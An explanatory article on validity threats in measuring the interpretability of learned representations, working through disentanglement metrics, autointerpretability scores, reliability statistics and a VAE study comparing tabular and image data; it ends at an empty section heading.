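# Validity threats when measuring the interpretability of learned representations

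## What representation scores are and the four kinds of validity

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work relies on measurement. A researcher applies a formula or test to the numbers a network computes internally, which produces a score that should rise as those numbers become easier for people to understand. Other researchers then use the scores to rank models and training methods. Whether a score justifies these rankings is a question of validity, a concept that psychologists and education researchers developed for experiments on people long before researchers began scoring neural networks.

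### Representations and latents

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for a given input, such as a picture or a sentence, is the network's representation of that input at that layer. People who work on language models usually call it an activation.

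The individual numbers in a learned representation rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers train networks to produce representations whose numbers do. Each number is called a latent, and a property that varies across the data, such as the position of an object or the language of a sentence, is called a factor. Ideally, each latent responds to only one factor, and disentanglement is the degree to which this holds.

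One network of this sort is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two halves. The encoder converts an input x into a mean and a variance for each latent, and the latent's value is a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The decoder then rebuilds the input from the draws. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

reconstruction error + β × KL(encoder's bell curves, standard bell curve)

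KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curves lie from the standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. A latent can carry information about the input only by departing from the standard curve. Every departure adds to the sum, so training keeps a latent in use only where it improves reconstruction enough to offset that addition. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and larger in a β-VAE, whose inventors hoped the larger value would make latents specialise. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave every VAE they trained ten latents. One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of synthetic 4,096-pixel pictures that vary in shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. In principle, a perfectly disentangled VAE could use one latent for each of these five factors and leave the other five latents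 unused.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for examining another model, whose activation h it takes as input. It usually has more latents than h has dimensions, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give the standard form in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. The encoder computes the latents z from h, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant offset and each column of D is a fixed direction for one latent. If only latents 17 and 402 are active, with values 3.1 and 0.8, the rebuilt activation is b plus 3.1 times direction 17 plus 0.8 times direction 402. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z), where Ω(z) penalises latent activity. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

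Neither training objective measures whether people can understand the latents. The VAE's objective rewards reconstruction and closeness to a standard normal distribution, and the SAE's rewards reconstruction and sparsity. Any interpretability is a by-product, so researchers have to check for it after training.

### Ways of scoring a representation

Checking is easiest when researchers built the data from known factors, as with dSprites, because those factors serve as the ground truth. The researchers make a table with a row for each latent and a column for each factor, and enter how strongly each latent is related to each factor. A metric then condenses the table into one number, which is high when each row has a single large entry. DCI, MIG and SAP are widely used metrics of this kind, and they differ in how they fill in and condense the table.

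Real data seldom come with labels for the underlying factors. Roy and colleagues used domain knowledge to sort the columns of their customer and wine tables into feature groups, and treated each group as a proxy for a factor. For language models, there isn't even an agreed list of candidate factors. *SAEBench* (2025), which ran eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs, says researchers train SAEs on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction fidelity because they lack these labels. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls such measures structural, because they check whether training achieved its aims, and distinguishes them from functional measures, which assess what an SAE is useful for. The choice of measure affects how SAEs rank. In *SAEBench*, the Matryoshka SAE did well on disentanglement and concept detection although it looked worse on the older proxies.

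Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses only the latents to predict a label the researcher already has, such as whether a sentence is in French. Roy and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The score is the probe's accuracy or its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). A high score shows that the latents contain the information, but not that the model under study uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that, for an SAE, the fair comparison is with a probe on the original activations, which may do just as well.

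Use is easier to test by intervention. In a VAE, the researcher moves one latent through its normal range, holds the others still, and records how much the decoder's output changes. An SAE needs more care because its reconstruction ĥ never quite equals the original activation h. If the researcher edits a latent and feeds the reconstruction back into the language model, both the edit and the reconstruction error change the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate these effects by changing the latents from z to z′ and inserting h + D(z′ − z), which leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Even then, the result is evidence about the effect of the edit, and the unedited model may reach its answer another way.

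The most common approach for SAEs uses language models to interpret latents. One model (the explainer) receives passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of that latent. A second model (the judge) uses only the description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. The autointerpretability score measures how well the judge predicts this. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty for SAEs, applied this method to 128 latents sampled from each SAE, recording their activity over two million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each latent, the explainer received 15 samples and the judge, GPT-5-mini, made predictions for 15 others. The judge matched human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Agreement can be this high with only a moderate correlation when one answer is much more common than the other.

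The term "autointerpretability score" refers to several quantities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four. In simulation, the judge uses a description of the latent to predict its activity token by token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. In detection, the judge sorts whole passages into active and inactive. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens within a passage are the right ones. Purity is high when the latent's strongest activity falls only on passages that fit the description.

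All of these numbers are used as measures of interpretability, but they measure different things, and an SAE can do well on one and badly on another. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four: whether an SAE recovers the structure that is really there, whether its latents have meanings a person can state and test, whether an explanation identifies the computation the model performs, and whether the latents are useful for a task.

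### The four kinds of validity

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines validity as "the approximate truth of an inference". Under this definition, validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a metric, not of the metric itself. For example, a probe's AUC of 0.80 may strongly support the conclusion that the latents contain information about income but give little support to the conclusion that a person could understand them.

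Shadish and colleagues open their account with Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle signs of when the people around him expected him to start and stop. The conclusion that Hans could do arithmetic was wrong, even though his taps were correct. A threat to validity is a specific way in which a conclusion can be wrong even though the data are as reported.

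The psychologist Donald Campbell first distinguished between kinds of validity in 1957. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself, and external validity concerned which populations and settings the effect would generalize to. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, kept both kinds and listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. In *Quasi-experimentation* (1979), Thomas Cook and Campbell added statistical conclusion validity (statistical validity for short) and construct validity. The 2002 book kept all four but broadened construct and external validity. Construct validity now covers how everything in a study is named, including its participants and settings, and external validity now covers changes in the treatment and measurements as well as in people and places.

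For all four kinds of validity, the treatment in a representation study is usually a training method or a type of model, and the outcome is the score.

| Kind | Question about an experiment | Question about a representation study |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Do the presumed cause and the outcome vary together, and how strongly? | Is the difference between two scores, or the association between a score and something else, more than noise? |
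| Internal | Did the presumed cause produce that variation? | Did the method that the author credits produce the difference within this study? |
| Construct | Do the particulars of the study fit the general names the researcher gives them? | Does the score measure interpretability, or whatever concept the author names? |
| External | Would the effect hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures? | Would the finding hold for other data, models and settings? |

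Roy and colleagues list the threats to their own findings under these four headings. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, similarly adapts them for education researchers who train classifiers, and acknowledges that other schemes exist, some of which cover test scores more thoroughly. A list of threats is easy to lengthen, so Shadish and colleagues ask how each threat would operate in the particular study, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not just possible, and whether it would push the result in the direction the researcher observed. A threat that would push the result the other way cannot explain the finding.

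Reliability is a different matter from validity. It is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. van der Ben and colleagues measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which for latents is

ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within the same latent across repeats)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) near 1 means that the differences between latents' scores are stable across repeats. Values under 0.50 count as poor. The ICC depends heavily on what the researcher varies between repeats. For simulation scores on the small language model Pythia-160M, the ICC was 0.86 when the descriptions were reworded but −0.02 when a new random set of example passages was drawn, so a latent's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next.

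A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still support the wrong conclusion. The reconstruction error of a trained SAE on a fixed set of activations is the same every time, but it doesn't measure interpretability. When *C²R* replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as judge, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the method, which is evidence of reliability across judges. Its comparison with human annotators suggests that the judge can stand in for people at this task, but leaves open whether success at the task amounts to understanding the latent. van der Ben and colleagues say they test only reliability, which they call a precondition for any claim of validity. The 2002 book classes unreliable measurement as a threat to statistical validity, because noise in a score obscures its relation to other variables.

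### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE with method A and another with method B on the same language model, then scores both with an autointerpretability pipeline on a single collection of news articles. The average score is 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, and the researcher writes that A "learns more interpretable representations". Even though the scores were calculated correctly, nearly every part of that claim could still be wrong.

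Statistical validity concerns the word "more" in the claim. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run of the same method gives a somewhat different SAE. If the researcher trains two more SAEs with each method and gets scores of 0.52 and 0.57 for A and 0.61 and 0.56 for B, the averages over three runs are about 0.56 for A and 0.57 for B. The original gap was within the normal variation between runs, so the claim lacks statistical validity.

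Now suppose that the gap survives twenty runs of each method. The word "learns" implies that method A caused the gap. But the researcher scored A with a new explainer model and copied B's scores from an older paper that used a weaker one. With the new explainer, B also reaches 0.60, so the gap came from the difference in explainers. Campbell and Stanley called this threat instrumentation, a change in the measuring instrument or the scorers that is mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. With human subjects, nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers who train networks can rerun the whole procedure with the same data and random seed and change one setting, though they still have to make sure that nothing else changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that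 comparisons between SAE designs match the average number of active latents, the training data and the way the researcher inserts the SAE into the model.

Suppose the researcher fixes this too, so that A really does cause the higher score. "Interpretable" may still be the wrong word. Most of A's latents respond to single words, such as "Monday" or "percent", so a language model can describe each one in a line and predict its activity well. B's latents respond to broader patterns, such as a quotation that contradicts the sentence before it. These are harder to summarize, but someone trying to explain the model's answers might learn more from them. The score measured how well a short description predicts activity. Calling that interpretability requires a further inference, which fails here. The cause can also be mislabeled. In *Internal Validity*, Trochim imagines pupils who improve at mathematics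 after using a computer tutoring program, but only because an adult sat beside them and gave them attention. Internal validity is intact because something in the study caused the improvement, but "computer program" is the wrong label for it. Similarly, "method A" could be the wrong label if the gain came from the learning rate recommended with it.

Finally, even if the score is a fair measure of what the researcher means by interpretability, the sentence puts no limit on where its claim applies. Suppose another group repeats the comparison on computer code and finds B ahead, 0.58 to 0.52. That result contradicts the general claim, but it would not contradict a claim limited to news articles and this language model.

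It is convenient to take the four kinds of validity in the order statistical, internal, construct, external, because each requires more evidence about the same result. Trochim, in *Introduction to Validity*, draws them as a staircase on which each question assumes a yes to the one below. For example, there is little point in asking why representation A scores higher than representation B if the difference disappears on retraining. Repeated runs are enough to establish whether there is a difference (statistical validity). Explaining it takes a comparison in which only the supposed cause differs (internal validity). Establishing what the difference is a difference in requires some account of interpretability from outside the study (construct validity), and generalising it requires data that the study does not contain (external validity).

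The staircase is only a guide to the order of work. A statement about a single score, with no comparison between methods, may involve no causal claim, in which case internal validity does not apply. Anglin begins with construct validity and leaves internal validity for last. A researcher who already doubts that the metric measures interpretability has good reason to start there too, before doing forty training runs.

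## An example: one study of autoencoders on tables and images

The study that Roy, Misra, Singh and Roy released in March 2026 is a real example, and more complicated than the imaginary contest between methods A and B. It used five types of VAE, five datasets and several scores that the researchers devised. They wanted to know whether findings about VAEs trained on images also hold for VAEs trained on tables, such as census records or lists of bank customers.

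### Why tables might be different

The same four researchers had already trained six types of VAE on five image datasets in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025). On dSprites, the β-VAE tripled the standard VAE's DCI disentanglement score, from 0.100 to 0.305, but its latents had less influence on the output. The researchers explained this as a trade-off in which a large β switches some latents off and the remaining ones specialise. That works only if the network has more latents than it needs. With ten latents, the β-VAE did better than the standard VAE on two datasets with five and six factors, and worse on two with seven and ten. It also did worse on another dataset with only five factors, so the number of factors can't fully explain the results.

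People use VAEs on tables to fill in missing values, detect anomalies and generate synthetic records, but several groups have suspected that lessons from images would not transfer. *Structural Equation–VAE* (2025) opens by observing that most VAEs struggle to produce disentangled latents from tables. Tjuawinata, Gunawan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Framework for Tabular Data Disentanglement*, attribute this to the complicated relationships between columns. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, offer a more specific reason. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a VAE can compress an image heavily and lose little. Table columns overlap less, so the same pressure to compress discards information the network needs.

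### The design

Roy and colleagues chose four tables and used dSprites as the image dataset.

| Dataset | Training examples | Numbers per example | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31,655 | about 100 | demographics, education, employment, financial |
| Credit Default | 21,000 | 23 | credit, payment status, bills, payments |
| Bank Marketing | 28,831 | about 50 | client, campaign, economic |
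| Wine Quality | 4,547 | 11 | acidity, sulfur, composition |
| dSprites | 49,000 | 4,096 | shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position, vertical position |

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, each with 14 features. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Because a network needs numbers as input, the researchers gave each category (each occupation, for instance) its own column of zeros and ones, which raised the number of features to about 100.

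dSprites is much tidier. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, drew a square, an ellipse and a heart at every combination of 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, which makes 737,280 pictures. Every combination occurs exactly once, so knowing the shape tells you nothing about the position. Age, education and occupation in a census are not like that.

For dSprites, the researchers grouped pixels instead of columns. They measured how much each pixel varied as each factor changed, and assigned the pixel to the factor that affected it most. The "shape" group is therefore a set of pixels, and perturbing them does not change one shape into another, such as a square into a heart.

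The five types of VAE differ in what training penalises. The first two are the standard VAE and a β-VAE with β = 4. FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the latents are from being statistically independent. A second network estimates the total correlation during training. The β-TC-VAE splits the KL term into three parts, one of which is total correlation, and gives that part extra weight. DIP-VAE-II penalises covariance between latents. The researchers trained each type on each of the five datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 runs.

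### From perturbations to scores

Two of the scores are based on the encoder. The researchers take an input, perturb all the features in one group, and record how far each latent's mean moves. They do this at three perturbation strengths and average the results. The averages form an importance matrix R, where R(g, d) is the average response of latent d to perturbing group g.

Each latent now has a column of responses, one per group. Dividing the column by its total turns it into a list of shares, P_d, and the next step is to ask how concentrated the shares are:

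concentration of latent d = 1 − H(P_d) ÷ log G, where H(P) = −Σ P log P

H is the entropy of the shares and G is the number of groups. The concentration ranges from 0, when the latent responds equally to every group and entropy is at its maximum of log G, to 1, when the latent responds to only one group and entropy is zero.

A latent in a wine VAE might have responses of 6, 3 and 1 to acidity, sulfur and composition, which are shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898. Dividing by log 3, which is 1.099, gives 0.817, so the concentration is 1 − 0.817 = 0.18. That is low for a latent that gets most of its response from one group. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 still give only 0.42.

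Modularity and Feature-Group Disentanglement (FGD) are both averages of this quantity over the latents:

Modularity = (1/D) × Σ (concentration of latent d)

FGD = Σ w_d × (concentration of latent d) ÷ Σ w_d

D is the number of latents, and w_d is the sum of latent d's column in R. Modularity counts every latent equally, whereas FGD gives more weight to those that respond more. Suppose the wine VAE had just one other latent, with responses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Modularity would be the plain average of 0.18 and 0.42, which is 0.30. FGD would be 0.20, because the first latent's column sum is ten times as large. Roy and colleagues present FGD as an extension of DCI to data without known factors.

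Modularity and FGD both depend on proportions, so a network whose latents all varied a thousand times less would get the same scores. Neither score can therefore be used to detect that a network has nearly stopped using its latents.

Causal Effect Strength (CES) can, because it measures the size of an effect. It also works in the other direction, from latent to output. The researchers encode an input x to get its latent means μ, set latent d to a series of values v, decode each altered version, and compare the result with the unaltered output:

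CES(d) = average over x and v of (1/n) × ‖decoder(μ with latent d set to v) − decoder(μ)‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, and n is the number of output values, so CES is an average change per column or pixel. The series has 51 evenly spaced values, from three standard deviations below the latent's mean for that input to three above. The standard deviation is either the spread of the latent's means across the dataset or the typical width of its bell curve for a single input, whichever is larger. The calculation does not use feature groups.

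In their 2025 paper, Roy and colleagues swept every latent from −3 to 3 and squared the changes. The standard VAE's CES on dSprites was 8.231 with that formula and is 0.168 with the new one. They also changed the formula for Modularity, so matching names don't make the two papers' numbers comparable.

The full framework has two more stages, which test which layers matter by swapping or freezing activity inside the encoder. In these encoders each layer feeds only the next, so freezing any one of them blocks nearly the whole signal. The freezing test gave almost the same result for every layer, dataset and type of VAE.

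### What they found

| Type of VAE | CES, tables | CES, dSprites | Modularity, tables | Modularity, dSprites | FGD, tables | FGD, dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| β-VAE | 0.043 | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.088 | 0.124 | 0.096 | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| FactorVAE | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
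| DIP-VAE-II | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| Mean | 0.113 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.144 |

Mean CES is lower on tables, though DIP-VAE-II shows almost no difference. Mean Modularity is also lower on tables, and low everywhere. A latent that divided its response among three groups at 55, 25 and 20 percent would have a concentration of 0.092, the average for tables. Roy and colleagues attribute the gap between tables and dSprites to correlated columns, which make it hard for a latent to respond to only one group. That is a reasonable guess, but all four tables contain real data, and the study has no table with independent columns to test it against.

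The abstract reports that Modularity is "approximately 50% lower" on tables than on images. That fits the standard VAE (0.087 against 0.167) and FactorVAE (0.066 against 0.126), but the average over all five types is 26% lower, and the β-VAE scores higher on tables. On FGD, which uses the same matrix and the same entropy, the average gap is only about 6%. So the size of the difference depends a good deal on whether latents that carry little information count as much as those that carry more.

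On Adult, the β-VAE's CES was 0.0003, against 0.078 for the standard VAE, and moving any of its latents barely changed the output. CES fell less sharply on the other tables, and on Credit Default the β-VAE kept more than half of the standard VAE's score (0.087 against 0.160). The β-VAE also reconstructed all four tables less accurately than the standard VAE did, and CES and reconstruction error were closely linked across the study.

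A CES this close to zero looks like posterior collapse, a known failure in which the encoder returns the standard bell curve for every input and the decoder returns the average of the data. The β-VAE's reconstruction error on Adult barely differed between the three seeds, as expected if all three networks had learned to output the same average. A narrow sweep would not explain the low CES, because a collapsed latent has a standard deviation of 1, so computing CES moves it from −3 to 3.

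Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for collapse in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. Collapse happens when the decoder's assumed noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. Multiplying the KL term by 4 changes the balance between the reconstruction and KL terms exactly as multiplying that noise variance by 4 would. A β-VAE therefore collapses at a lower noise variance than a standard VAE, and lower still on data whose columns don't vary together.

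If that is what happened on Adult, the result reflects the choice of β = 4 as much as the use of tables. Roy and colleagues used that value throughout and acknowledge that the collapse may be specific to it. Lang and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset, settling on 0.3 for white wine and 150 for photographs of faces. These values depend partly on how the code adds up reconstruction error, but a 500-fold range suggests that the same β does not regularize models equally strongly on every dataset.

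Roy and colleagues advise against the β-VAE for tables with mixed column types, and their CES and reconstruction results support this. They also call it the worst performer on tables "by every metric we measured", but their averages contradict this, since it has the highest Modularity and FGD of the five. They suggest these scores are high because the few latents still active had to take on narrow roles. Both scores ignore magnitude, so the high values could also come from lopsided responses in latents that hardly respond.

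The researchers also found that CES accounted for nine of the eleven statistically significant differences between types of VAE. When they trained classifiers on the latents, specificity was the best predictor of AUC, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 75 models. Specificity is high when moving a latent changes only a few output values. Modularity and FGD had correlations with AUC of 0.04 and 0.21, neither significant. They therefore recommend specificity over Modularity for choosing a VAE for tables.

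### The threats the researchers list

Roy and colleagues acknowledge threats to four kinds of validity. Under statistical validity, they say that the study may miss small differences, and that pooling the datasets assumes each type of VAE has the same effect on all of them, which the β-VAE's results appear to contradict. Under internal validity, they say that their choice of feature groups could affect the scores, although a comparison with random groups reassured them, and that CES is unreliable for a network that has not finished training. Under construct validity, they say that FGD treats feature groups as separate factors, when the columns within a group may be correlated. Under external validity, they say that four tables cannot represent all tabular data, since they omit time series and other types, and that dSprites is an idealised stand-in for images.

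## Statistical validity: whether a difference between scores is more than noise

Even networks trained in the same way almost never get exactly the same score, so before explaining a gap between two methods, a researcher has to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance. If that estimate is too low, the researcher can report false positives, which are differences that disappear when someone repeats the study. A study with too few repeats or scores that are too noisy can also miss real differences (false negatives).

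Roy and colleagues found eleven significant differences between types of VAE, nine of them in CES, their measure of how much a latent affects the output. Whether those differences are more than noise depends on what counts as a repeat.

### Sources of variation

A score depends on several things that a researcher could have done differently without changing the method under test.

| Source | What changes between repeats |
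|---|---|
| Training seed | The starting weights and the order of the training data, and so the trained network itself |
| Evaluation seed | Whatever the scoring code does at random, such as choosing latents or splitting the data for a probe |
| Sampled examples | The passages that the explainer and the judge receive |
| Text corpus | The collection those passages come from |
| Explaining model | The language model that writes the descriptions |
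| Wording | The phrasing of the prompt or of the description |

Which sources of noise matter depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that one particular SAE beats another can repeat only the evaluation, without varying the training seed. But to show that one training method beats another, the researcher has to train several SAEs with each method, because repeatedly scoring the same SAE doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

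### How stable autointerpretability scores are

van der Ben and colleagues varied four of these sources one at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed to score about 250 latents in each experiment. They tried four text corpora, five random draws of example passages, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and four wordings of each description. For each draw, they picked 10 passages at random from the 100 on which the latent was most active. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

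Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that lies between latents. If the variance between latents is 0.04 and the variance within a latent is 0.01, the ICC is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.80, and a latent that scores well once will probably score well again. If the variance within a latent rises to 0.12, the ICC falls to 0.25. An estimate can be slightly negative because the calculation subtracts the variance between latents expected from noise, and sometimes subtracts too much.

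In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

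Rewording a description makes little difference to simulation or detection. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the rewordings, which could have made its judgments look steadier than they are, but rewordings by GPT-4o-mini gave similar ICCs on Pythia (0.80 and 0.87). Fuzzing scores are unstable whichever factor is varied. The draw of examples matters most for simulation and purity, and checking that the descriptions agree would not reveal this. On all five draws, the explainer described latent 2208 of the Pythia SAE in almost the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

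The ranking of latents is just as unstable. On Pythia, the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as two random sets of ten would. With some 240 latents, that is less than one shared latent on average. Researchers often choose the highest-scoring latents to study or to steer a model with, and here that choice would be close to random.

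van der Ben and colleagues then compared this noise with the differences between three SAE architectures. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% of the variance to the random draw and less than 7% to architecture. Their appendix gives 50% and 2% for the same quantities, but the order is the same. These are shares of the variance from the five sources they varied and leave out differences between latents. The four pipeline choices together outweighed architecture for every metric on both models.

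The corpus results are harder to interpret because, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, a latent may be specific to one kind of text. If it responds to a pattern in computer code, a low score on Wikipedia is correct, and the low ICC reflects a property of the latent. They argue that this can't fully explain the results, because the ten best latents also fail to overlap between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. But the overlap figure they cite for that pair, 0.68 times chance, is the one their appendix gives for all pairs of the four corpora on Pythia, so it can't establish their claim about the Pile and C4 in particular.

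On Pythia, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If chance affected each latent separately, these averages would barely differ, since the standard error of an average over 240 latents is only about 0.02. On Apertus the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the same draws scored high or low on both models. Something common to each draw must have shifted most of its scores together. Such a shift would make a comparison between two papers that used different draws unreliable, but it would largely cancel out in a paper that scored both SAEs on the same draw. The variance shares are therefore a strong argument against comparing scores across papers, the practice van der Ben and colleagues set out to test, and a weaker one against comparisons within a single pipeline.

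A comparison within a single pipeline can still mislead. On Pythia, simulation scores averaged 0.60 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.76 for the standard SAE. This gap of 0.44 standard deviations would be significant in an ordinary t-test, even with only 100 latents from each SAE. But the comparison included only one trained SAE of each kind, so the test would show only that these two SAEs differ. Showing that the architectures differ would take more training runs.

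### How large a gap has to be

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured evaluation noise and training noise separately. To measure evaluation noise, Chanin ran six of the SAEBench evaluations five times each, with different evaluation seeds, on one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma-2-2b. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation.

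That spread determines how far apart two scores must be before the gap means anything. Suppose a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each, and each score has standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known exactly, 95% of differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. To allow for the uncertainty in s, the 1.96 of the normal distribution becomes 2.776, the corresponding value of the t distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom:

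minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The minimum reliable difference varies widely between evaluations. In sae-probes, the scoring code trains small probes on 113 classification tasks and lets each probe use only a few latents. With five latents, s was 0.002, so the minimum reliable difference is 0.008. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The scoring code switches off the latents most closely associated with gender, and the score is the share of the bias that this removes. With 500 latents switched off, s was 0.022, so the minimum reliable difference is 0.086. A gap of 0.03 between two SAEs would therefore be reliable on sae-probes but could be noise on SCR.

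The threshold doesn't transfer well from one SAE to another. On an SAE for GPT-2 small, the same version of SCR had s = 0.060, which puts the minimum reliable difference at 0.24, above that SAE's average score of 0.22. On an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, s was only 0.007. A researcher who relies on a small difference needs to rerun the evaluation on the SAEs being compared.

Averaging over S evaluation seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold to t × s × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27s for three seeds and 1.46s for five. Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula and would produce too many false positives.

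Autointerpretability scores varied little in this test (s = 0.004). This need not contradict van der Ben and colleagues, because Chanin's figure is for an average over 1,000 latents. If chance moved each latent's score by 0.1, independently of the others, the average would move by only 0.1 ÷ √1000, or about 0.003. An SAE's average score can therefore be reliable even when the scores of its individual latents are not. Chanin also kept the same corpus and explainer, so the test doesn't measure two of the sources of variation in the table above.

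### What changes when training starts again

To measure training noise, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, in which groups of latents of increasing size must each reconstruct the activation on their own. The variants differed only in the number of group sizes sampled at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored each run at nine points during training, which gives 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 values of each score.

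The variance then splits into differences between variants, differences between seeds for the same variant, and differences between snapshots of the same run. For a probe limited to a single latent, on SAEBench's original five datasets, variants accounted for 5% of the variance and training seeds for 71%. For SCR with 10 latents, variants accounted for 9% and seeds for 45%. Sae-probes with one latent did better, with 27% from variants and 8% from seeds.

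With so little variance between variants, the "best" SAE depends on the seed. For SCR with 10 latents, a different one of the four variants scored highest on each of the three training seeds. The same happened for nine of the 34 scores Chanin examined. As Chanin notes, this is what chance would produce. When four variants are equally good, the probability of three different winners is 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, so 34 scores of pure noise would give about 13 such cases. The scores with a consistent winner are more informative. For nine scores, the same variant won all three times, where chance would give about two. These nine include sae-probes with five latents and several measures of reconstruction, although they favour different variants.

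Chanin treats a variant share above 20% as reliable evidence of a real difference, because simulated noise almost never produced one that large. But the simulation used 108 independent values, whereas the nine snapshots of each training run are not independent. A stricter check counts each run once. If the variants were equally good, the variance between their three-run averages would be about a third of the variance between runs. One of the scores above 20% is RAVEL disentanglement, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a city without changing others. Its two variances are about equal, so their ratio is roughly three times what chance would give. That falls short of the roughly four times required by a 5% test with four variants of three runs each. Sae-probes passes easily, at about ten times chance with one latent and eight times with five.

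Chanin also tracked longer training runs of four SAEs that differed much more from each other, with one seed each. For every score, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs by the jitter between snapshots. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for autointerpretability, and about 1 or less for two of the three RAVEL scores. At a ratio of 1, a ranking based on a single snapshot is almost no evidence of which SAE is better.

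A score that measures quality should also rise as an SAE trains, but some scores fell. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents that one probe depends on leaves other probes unharmed. With 50 or more latents switched off, TPP fell for all four SAEs. SCR with 10 latents fell for two of them, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens of training, or about 0.09 and 0.05 over the whole run. Both declines exceed 0.031, the minimum reliable difference that Chanin calculated for this score on the Gemma Scope SAE, so they are unlikely to be noise. It is more likely that SCR measures something other than quality, as Chanin's tests on synthetic data with known features also suggest.

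### Fifteen pairs from five datasets

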